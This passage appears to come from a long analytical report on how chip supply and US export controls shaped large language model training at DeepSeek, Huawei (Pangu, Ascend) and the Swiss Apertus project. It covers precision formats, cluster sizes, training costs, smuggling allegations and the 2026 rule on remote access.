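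DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Its format has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.125. Developers normally scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits the format. If one number is a million times bigger than the others, the others round to zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups separately, so that an extreme number could affect the rounding of only its own group. Each group was 128 numbers for intermediate results and a block of 128 by 128 for parameters.

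The H800 also rounds too coarsely when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial total to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive calculations, including attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

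DeepSeek dropped another number format because it did not suit the chips. The format stores the logarithms of numbers, and DeepSeek's engineers hoped to use it to compress data sent between GPUs. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But Nvidia's GPUs calculate logarithms slowly, and Zhao and colleagues found that converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead. This is a small example of the hardware lottery, but export controls did not cause it, because the H100 has the same weakness.

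### Calculating while the data travel

Even with fewer copies to send, communication between the experts took about as long as the calculation. A GPU that did one after the other would have spent about half its time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that works on two batches at once, so a GPU calculates for one batch while it exchanges data for the other. The schedule requires two copies of the parameters, but each GPU holds so few parameters that the second copy takes up little memory.

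Communication also uses part of the processor. During training, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor units (15%) to send, forward and combine data. These 20 could otherwise have done arithmetic, but DeepSeek gave that up to avoid leaving all 132 units idle for much longer. Its engineers asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common method splits each layer's weights across several GPUs, which then have to exchange results within the layer. That exchange is inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. Without tensor parallelism, DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

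### Which limits came from the export rules

DeepSeek's engineers present the design as a response to the H800, but most of the limits they dealt with also apply to the H100.

| Design choice | Main limit | Does the limit also apply to H100s? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Total arithmetic | Yes |
| At most four machines per token | Links between machines | Yes, standard H100 machines use an equally fast network |
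| Compressed attention memory | Memory | Yes, both chips hold 80 gigabytes |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic speed and memory | Yes, both chips are equally fast |
| DualPipe and the 20 units set aside | Links between machines | Yes |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Links inside a machine | Much less, because NVLink is more than twice as fast |

Only tensor parallelism depends mainly on the links that Nvidia slowed down. Sending each token to at most four machines would make at least as much sense on H100s, where NVLink is even faster relative to the network. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the slower NVLink did not limit the routing. NVLink could pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per machine without adding delay, or about 13 across four machines, and the model uses only eight.

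The limited number of chips better explains the rest of the design. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. A laboratory that can't add chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one. The controls could therefore have encouraged DeepSeek to use a mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, even though they left the H800 able to compute as fast as the H100.

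### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training from the time its chips spent on the job, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training on answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

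The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said that the figure excluded earlier research and trials of designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and most of the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. A company repeating the work from scratch would have needed far more, because it would not have known in advance which design to use.

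The run still used relatively little GPU time. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100 hours for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used, for a similar number of training tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Llama needs about ten times as many operations per token, 2,448 billion against 250 billion. Because the two ratios are so close, DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts can explain nearly all of the difference in GPU hours.

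The rest of the engineering probably did more to prevent losses than to put DeepSeek ahead. During the main run, each H800 did about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a developer can expect from an H100 with 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, which could have been twice as fast, so communication and other overheads must have used up much of the gain. Those overheads would have been larger without DualPipe and the limit on machines. By this measure DeepSeek was much more efficient than Meta, although the 809-model study, which probably overstated V3's compute, rates its efficiency as modest.

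### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek had more chips than the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. Its parent, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek also disclosed in early 2025 that it had used up to 278 machines at once to answer users' questions with V3 and R1. Each machine had eight H800s, for a total of 2,224, more than the training cluster.

The larger estimates are disputed. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not talk about because of the export controls. He gave no evidence, and his company sold its services to DeepSeek's American competitors. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but it counted all chips of the H100's generation that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use between them, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.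 Most of the others were H20s, much slower chips that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, and some of those were still on order.

In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both had an interest in the dispute, since the official was defending a policy and Nvidia its sales, and neither published a count. DeepSeek almost certainly had several times 2,048 chips if the A100s are included, but there is no good public evidence on whether it had thousands of smuggled H100s.

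The number of chips DeepSeek had matters mainly because it limited how many trials the company could run before the final training run. In a year, 2,048 H800s can supply enough chip-hours for about six runs the size of V3's, and 10,000 can supply enough for 31. If SemiAnalysis is right about the larger number, DeepSeek could test many more designs than its training cluster suggests, and a shortage of chips explains less of its efficiency.

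### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

Many commentators concluded in early 2025 that the export controls had backfired. They argued that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to find efficient methods that its richer competitors had not needed, and that this helped it catch up.

Meta's choices give this some support. In 2024 it had 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model and decided against a mixture of experts because it thought a conventional design would train more stably. Meta had enough chips to use all 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek would have needed at least about a year and a half to train such a model on 2,048 H800s, even at the speed it achieved with V3.

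But developers with unrestricted chips had invented most of the methods. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and DeepSeek compares its version with GShard, another Google design. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and xAI released one a few months later. Google researchers had found ways to reduce the memory that attention uses. Nvidia already supplied software for 8-bit training, though Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had used the method before V3. DeepSeek took the idea of training a model to predict several tokens at once from researchers at Meta, and used it to make V3 write about 1.8 times as fast.

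Developers with plenty of chips kept adopting these methods after V3. Meta switched to a mixture of experts for Llama 4 in April 2025 and trained the largest version with 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs. OpenAI used a mixture of experts in the open-weight models it released that August. Llama 4 shows that the methods are worth using even for a company with far more chips, which can use the saved computing power for a larger model or more users. Meta may have been copying DeepSeek, however, so Llama 4 doesn't show that Meta would have made the change without DeepSeek's example.

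Chinese developers did not all respond to scarcity in the same way. Alibaba faced the same export rules, yet its Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024, uses all its parameters for every token. Alibaba is much bigger and had other ways to get computing capacity, but the difference in design suggests that DeepSeek's choices also depended on its staff, who could write their own communication software and had run a large cluster for years. Scarcity probably explains why DeepSeek combined so many of these methods so early, but it is a poor explanation for where the methods came from.

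Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the controls did not necessarily fail. Judging that would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with as many chips as it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips were. Liang also co-wrote the paper that attributes the cluster's size to regulation. He had a reason to complain about the controls, but if DeepSeek did not want more GPUs, it is hard to explain why it built a network for eight times as many as the cluster had.

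Dario Amodei of Anthropic used a similar argument in January 2025 to call for stricter controls. He wrote that V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in training costs, and that companies use efficiency gains to train better models, so more chips still help. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the argument fits what Meta did with Llama 4. The equation from the 809-model study gives a rough estimate of how much the missing chips mattered. With eight times the compute, V3's MMLU-Pro score would have risen from 73% to between 81% and 85%, depending on which of the study's two estimates of the effect of compute is used.

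Liang's complaint shows that the controls hindered DeepSeek, but not that they achieved their purpose. According to CSET, that purpose was to limit China's ability to train large AI systems for weapons and other military uses. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 came close to the leading closed models of its time. That counts against the 2022 rule and suggests that officials were right to decide a year later that slower links were not much of an obstacle.

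V3 is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until that rule took effect. A ban on new sales has little effect on a laboratory that already has enough chips for its next model. The effect should grow as the laboratory needs larger clusters and its old chips become outdated, so DeepSeek's later models, some of which run on Huawei's chips, are a better test.

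## Pangu and DeepSeek's later models: the move to Huawei chips

Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips have one main domestic alternative, the Ascend chips made by the telecommunications company Huawei. In spring 2025 Huawei published papers on three language models, all called Pangu, that it had trained on Ascend chips. DeepSeek has moved to Ascend more slowly, first for inference and later, by most accounts, for training.

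Training is harder than inference because one slow or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others, while a fault during inference stops only one of many copies of the model. A model that runs well on Huawei's chips may still have been trained on Nvidia's.

### Three models trained on Ascend

Pangu Ultra is a conventional model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra* (2025). By the usual formula, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei split the model's layers among groups of chips that worked in sequence, and better scheduling cut the chips' idle time from 30% to 7%. Huawei reports a utilisation above 50%, meaning the model's own calculations used more than half of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

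Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, was harder to train efficiently. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a utilisation of 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before software improvements. The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 is similar in size and structure, and DeepSeek's figures imply about 3.2 million tokens a second on 2,048 H800s. Each H800 therefore processed about six times as many tokens a second as each Ascend chip, though DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic explains part of the difference.

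The third model, Pangu Pro MoE, has 72 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. All these figures come from Huawei, which sells the chips and had an interest in showing that they could train large models.

### Ten thousand designs on a simulator

Huawei could not afford to train many models of 700 billion parameters to find out which suited its chips. It began with small trial models, which did better with 256 experts in each layer than with 64 or 128, and hardly better still with 512. It then set the total size at about 700 billion parameters and used a rule of thumb about depth and width to narrow the choice to about 10,000 designs. (Width is the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.)

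For each design, a simulator estimated how long a cluster of Ascend 910B chips would spend calculating, reading memory and exchanging data. It tried different ways of dividing the model among the chips to find the fastest. Huawei compared the designs' speeds in training and inference, shortlisted eight, and chose one with 61 layers and a width of 7,680.

The simulator predicted that one step of the real training run would take 15.5 seconds, but it took 17.2. Its estimate for a small model on 128 chips was also about 10% too fast, because it modelled the chips as sharing the work perfectly. If the error is similar for every design, the ranking of the designs still holds. In simulation, the chosen design trained nearly 15% faster than the same design with 66 layers, although about half of that difference comes from having fewer layers to calculate. Some of the other differences between the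 final candidates were only about 4%, which is too small to trust.

Huawei attributes the result to the Ascend chip's high arithmetic speed relative to the speed of its memory and links. Widening a layer adds more arithmetic than data traffic, so it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The chip also multiplies tables of numbers in blocks of 16 by 16. Huawei therefore favoured dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into these blocks after the model is split among several chips.

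The winner nevertheless looks very much like DeepSeek-V3. One of the other finalists has the same number of layers, width and number of experts as V3, and the winner is only 7% wider than V3. Huawei also adopted the compressed attention memory DeepSeek designed. The search ranked designs by speed alone and started from a structure that already worked on Nvidia's GPUs, so it could adjust the model to Ascend but was unlikely to find a radically different design.

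### One expert from every group

The chips had a clearer effect on how Pangu Pro MoE chooses its experts. Suppose 24 experts sit on four chips, six on each, and the model selects the eight highest-scoring experts for a token. One chip may hold four of the eight while another holds none. The layer isn't finished until the busiest chip has run its four selected experts, so the idle chip has to wait.

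Huawei's solution, described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), is to treat the experts on each chip as a group and take the same number from every group. In the example, the model picks the best two of the six experts on each chip. Every chip then runs two experts, and the layer takes about half as long. Huawei measures the problem like this:

imbalance = (load on the busiest chip − load on the least busy chip) / number of tokens

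A chip's load is the number of times it has to run one of its experts. In a simulation with 64 experts on eight chips, eight experts per token and a batch of 16 tokens, selecting experts at random almost always gave some chips a higher load than others. Grouping the experts eliminates this imbalance if the operator gives each chip one group.

Pangu Pro MoE has 64 experts in eight groups of eight and, for each token, uses the best one from each group. If a token's two best experts are in the same group, the model can use only one of them. This rule excludes more than 99% of the possible combinations of eight experts, leaving about 16.8 million out of 4.4 billion. The model trains under the rule from the start, so it can probably learn to work around it. Huawei reports better test scores than those of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to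 isolate the effect of grouping.

Huawei's rule spreads each token's experts evenly to prevent waiting, nearly the opposite of DeepSeek-V3's four-machine limit, which concentrates them to reduce traffic. Both constraints stay in the finished models.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had not trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. The group compared how widely the attention parameters vary from layer to layer in different models, and found a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model. It said that some of the code came from open-source projects and that it had followed their licences. An anonymous person who claimed to work on the Pangu team then made similar but wider accusations.

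The two models have the same width and the same numbers of layers and attention components, as they would if Huawei had started from Qwen. But these dimensions are ordinary, and Huawei says it chose them by simulating many candidates on its inference hardware. Models with similar designs and training may also be highly correlated. No independent body has settled the matter. If the accusation is true, part of the training took place on Alibaba's chips, so Pangu Pro MoE is weaker evidence of what Ascend can do. The grouping of experts would still be Huawei's own adaptation.

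### DeepSeek tries Ascend for R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its reasoning model R1 that January. Huawei sent engineers to help train the successor, R2, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the chips. The sources complained of unstable hardware, slow links and poor software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, and R2 missed its planned May launch. Slow data labelling also contributed to the delay.

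Huawei was training its own large models on Ascend at about the same time. If both accounts are right, Huawei could use its chips for this work, but one of the best engineering teams outside the company could not yet do so. That would suggest that software and experience mattered as much as the chips themselves.

### What DeepSeek trained V4 on

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would run it. DeepSeek had tested its method of spreading experts over many chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026).

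Huawei's announcement concerned inference, and Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* points out that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used for training. Some news reports still treated the announcement as proof that V4 was a product of Chinese chips. The headline of Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026), for example, calls it "built on Chinese chips".

The reports that specifically cover training point to Nvidia chips. In February a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in a possible breach of US export controls. The official declined to explain how the government knew, according to the Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. In May two chip industry sources told the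 New York Times that DeepSeek had still relied on Nvidia for training. It was unclear how DeepSeek had got access to the chips, but it could have rented them abroad, according to the article, which The Business Times reprinted as *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*.

DeepSeek did not necessarily need smuggled chips for the main run. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which by the usual formula takes

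6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times the compute of V3. At the same speed, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have done this training in a little over five months, not counting trial runs and further training. V4 was therefore probably trained on Nvidia chips, but the claim about Blackwells comes from only one unnamed official.

V4 also removes the limit on how many machines a token's experts can occupy, one of the constraints that V3's cluster had imposed on the model. DeepSeek redesigned how it divides the work so that training stayed efficient. It put more effort into saving memory and arithmetic on long texts. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the attention memory that V3.2 needs and 27% of the arithmetic for each new token. These savings matter most in inference.

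In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the parameters, so this was real training on Ascend, but it started from a finished model and did none of the main training run, which needs far more computing.

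### Smuggled chips and the H200

Other developers besides DeepSeek are also suspected of using banned chips. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that China had several large clusters of smuggled chips, including Blackwells, though far too few to meet the demand for training. Hindustan Times, which reprinted the article, also reports that people familiar with the matter allege the data-centre company Megaspeed arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to reach China.

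A legal route opened in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most advanced chip at the time. In January the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limited sales to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States and required Chinese buyers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

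In April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate committee that no H200s had gone to China. American lawmakers wanted closer oversight of how the chips were used, and the Chinese government was telling companies to buy domestic chips. Access to Nvidia's chips therefore depended on both governments.

### TileLang and the shared design of chips

Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, its collection of programming tools and ready-made routines. A developer who changes chips has to replace or rewrite those routines. DeepSeek wrote much of V4's code in TileLang, a language for programming accelerators. TileLang lets programmers describe a calculation at a higher level and leaves more of the chip-specific detail to software.

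TileLang has supported the Ascend 950 directly since 30 September 2026. It also works with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple, so DeepSeek can use it without committing to Huawei. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the two companies worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek also released Ascend versions of its routines for multiplying matrices and for sending data between experts. According to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), it measured the performance of the data-sending routines on an experimental set-up that engineers had tuned by hand. The results may therefore not carry over to a full training run.

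The cooperation now extends to chip design. Exame, citing The Information, reports that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and use DeepSeek's suggestions about calculation and data transfer in new chips. DeepSeek's engineers had published similar requests in their description of V3, but Nvidia had little reason to design a chip for a customer it could barely supply. Unlike most researchers in Hooker's account of the hardware lottery, DeepSeek has some say in which models the next chip will suit. This could help DeepSeek's own model designs and make unrelated ones harder to run on Huawei's hardware.

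### V5: a plan or a training run?

In September 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed. Huawei would deliver the chips between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*.

Reports disagree about whether DeepSeek has begun training its next big model, V5. In early November the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to use Ascend for V5's main training, having used it mostly for inference until then. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, puts the start in 2027. Later in November, sources told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. Both accounts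 could be true if DeepSeek has started trials or an early stage of training on the chips it already has. No one outside DeepSeek can yet judge the result.

Huawei makes different versions of the Ascend 950 for different jobs. According to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), the 950DT, for training and for writing answers, has 144 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR, for reading prompts, has 128 gigabytes and reads it at 1.6 terabytes a second. Reading a prompt takes less memory traffic per token than writing an answer, so slower and presumably cheaper memory is enough. The 950DT has more memory than an H100 and reads it slightly faster, but the R2 episode shows why good specifications don't guarantee a successful training run.

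### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, many Chinese laboratories trained their models on Nvidia chips rented in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. This appeared to be legal because the US Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

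The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such a company later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get one. The Commerce Department will consider applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

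The department also began requiring licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report their shipments. The stated purpose is to make it harder for companies in the restricted countries to train advanced models, which the department fears could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks.

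A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 units of the arithmetic score used in the earlier export rules, at one data centre or at several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, 760 H100s could repeat V3's main training run in just under five months, while V4-Pro's would take about 14 months. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips without a licence to train a model like those of 2024, but it would struggle to train a newer one in a reasonable time. The limit restricts inference less, because a company could in principle run copies of its model in several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in each.

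Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese laboratories. Bankers are already reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for a Singapore company that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese firms are also looking at data centres in America and Europe that they could use through local entities. The rule may face a legal challenge. The department maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented chips, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats as somewhat surprising. Yet the department had also supported a bill that would have explicitly given it the power to regulate them.

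### Rationing and slower research

On 15 November DeepSeek's users began to run into new limits. The free service capped each input at about 40,000 characters, closed long conversations after a week without use, and set a daily quota. Some people used it up in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). The paid service for developers kept its own rules. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek was moving computing capacity from its chatbot to training.

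Demand had also jumped. In one week of October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model processed 33.6 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. That was more than four times the weekly figure in late July, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026). The article also reports eight outages since the start of October. The two explanations are compatible, since more users and more training would compete for the same chips.

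Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had similar trouble earlier. It stopped taking new subscribers in July, soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model, Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. In October it apologised for limiting the use of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also changed the model's settings so that the model wrote shorter outputs and handed fewer tasks to helper programs, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*. This changed how the system behaves, not only how much people can use it. Moonshot presented the change as a way to stop wasting customers' quotas, but it would also have reduced the load on its chips.

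These limits all began before the remote-access rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused them. Rationing alone doesn't prove that export controls are to blame either, since Anthropic rationed Claude in the same year despite having far more chips. But Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 and raise its limits almost at once, while a Chinese company had no comparable supplier at home.

The shortage seems to have affected research too. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their work, especially the release of new models, had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) also describes slower releases, and reports that several companies are looking for growth in applications and other software built around their models. The engineers did not say how much of the delay the chip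 shortage caused, and none described a model their company had abandoned.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. The Ascend 950PR does 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations a second and probably about half as many at 8 bits, which is 45% of an H100's 8-bit rate. If the planned chips are Ascend 950s, 750,000 of them would equal about 340,000 H100s by that measure, roughly a fifth of the computing power OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

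The main obstacle is manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC made many of Huawei's chips until the United States tightened its controls. Huawei now relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose chips have more defects and use more power than foreign ones. Other US controls keep the best chip-making equipment out of China. Huawei compensates by linking many weaker chips, but that requires even more chips from SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

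### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, long argued that export controls would push China to develop its own chips and that the United States would lose its influence there. Nvidia had an interest in selling to China, but people with less to gain agree with part of his argument. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research says the controls are "forcing China to build an alternative stack". DeepSeek's history supports this. Chinese laboratories kept training on Nvidia chips for as long as they could get them, despite pressure from their own government. Each company that moves to Ascend gives Huawei revenue and engineering help it would otherwise lack.

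Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to become independent of American chips. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says Chinese leaders believe they cannot depend on technology from democracies. Huawei announced its first Ascend training chip in 2018, four years before the first export controls on AI chips. Beijing later discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington was willing to allow them, which is stronger evidence. But by then China had been under the controls for three years and had good reason to doubt that the supply would last, so its reaction doesn't show what it would have done without the controls.

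The disagreement is partly about two different things, government funding for chips and AI laboratories' decisions to buy them. Without the controls, China's government would probably still have paid for a domestic chip industry, but the country's best AI laboratories would probably not have bought its chips so soon. The controls on chips give Huawei those customers, while the controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many chips it can sell them. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks that losing access to American chips could speed up China's efforts, but she expects the results to "take a while".

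## Apertus and university research: what gets built on public machines

Companies built nearly all the large language models described so far. Few universities own enough accelerators to train one, but some can get time on a public supercomputer. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, trained a model called Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer run by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), their partner in the Swiss AI Initiative. They released the model in September 2025.

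Researchers on a public machine usually have fewer chips than a company and different aims, so it is hard to tell whether the hardware or the aims shaped a model. Apertus helps separate the two because its larger version took about as much training compute as Meta's Llama 3 70B.

### Six million GPU-hours on Alps

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one used 2,048 GPUs at first and later 4,096. Its main run took about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both roughly twice the figures for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers estimate that they could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

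BLOOM, an earlier open model, shows how a fixed grant of computing time can limit a model. BigScience, an international group of researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The group had about a million GPU-hours and ran tests to find the design that would use them best. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters but only 366 billion training tokens, about two per parameter, compared with more than 200 for Apertus 70B. The grant set the total compute, but the group divided it between parameters and tokens by the rule of the time, which favoured parameters too heavily. By the usual formula, BLOOM took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth as much as Apertus 70B.

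Researchers in many sciences share Alps, and nobody had run a job as large as the Apertus training run on it before. Early in the run, a slow shared file system and a fault in Nvidia's driver software made the training speed vary widely. CSCS also had to raise its limit on how long a job can run, to 48 hours, and it reserved part of the machine for large jobs. Each training job queued the next one before its own time ran out.

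### Results against commercial models

The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured for the finished chat versions. OLMo 2 is a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also publishes its training data and code.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
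| General knowledge in 15 languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Common sense in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |
| School mathematics | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |

Apertus was clearly behind the commercial models of its size, even on questions about Switzerland. It did better on common sense in many languages and on Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language. It scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating one written variety of Romansh into German, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3.

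The researchers attribute some of the gap in mathematics and coding to Apertus lacking a further stage of training that most rivals had. But the gap on MMLU already existed before any chat training, when Apertus 70B scored 65.2% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9%.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also handles images and audio, and the Swiss team again trained it on Alps, according to IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports more than four million downloads but says that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the model's competitiveness. The Swiss AI Initiative claims that Apertus is competitive with the top open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the strongest open-weight models are now far bigger. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

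### What the hardware explains

A shortage of chips for the main training run can't explain the gap. Llama 3 70B used about as much compute as Apertus, DeepSeek-V3 used half as much, and OLMo 2 32B beat Apertus on MMLU with roughly a fifth as much.

The choice of languages explains part of the difference. About 40% of Apertus's training text was not in English, compared with about 8% for Llama 3, so Apertus was trained on less English. That probably helps to explain why OLMo 2, which concentrates on English, beat Apertus on MMLU but lost to it on both tests of knowledge in other languages. But Llama also beat Apertus on those two tests, so the other causes must lie in the data or the training method.

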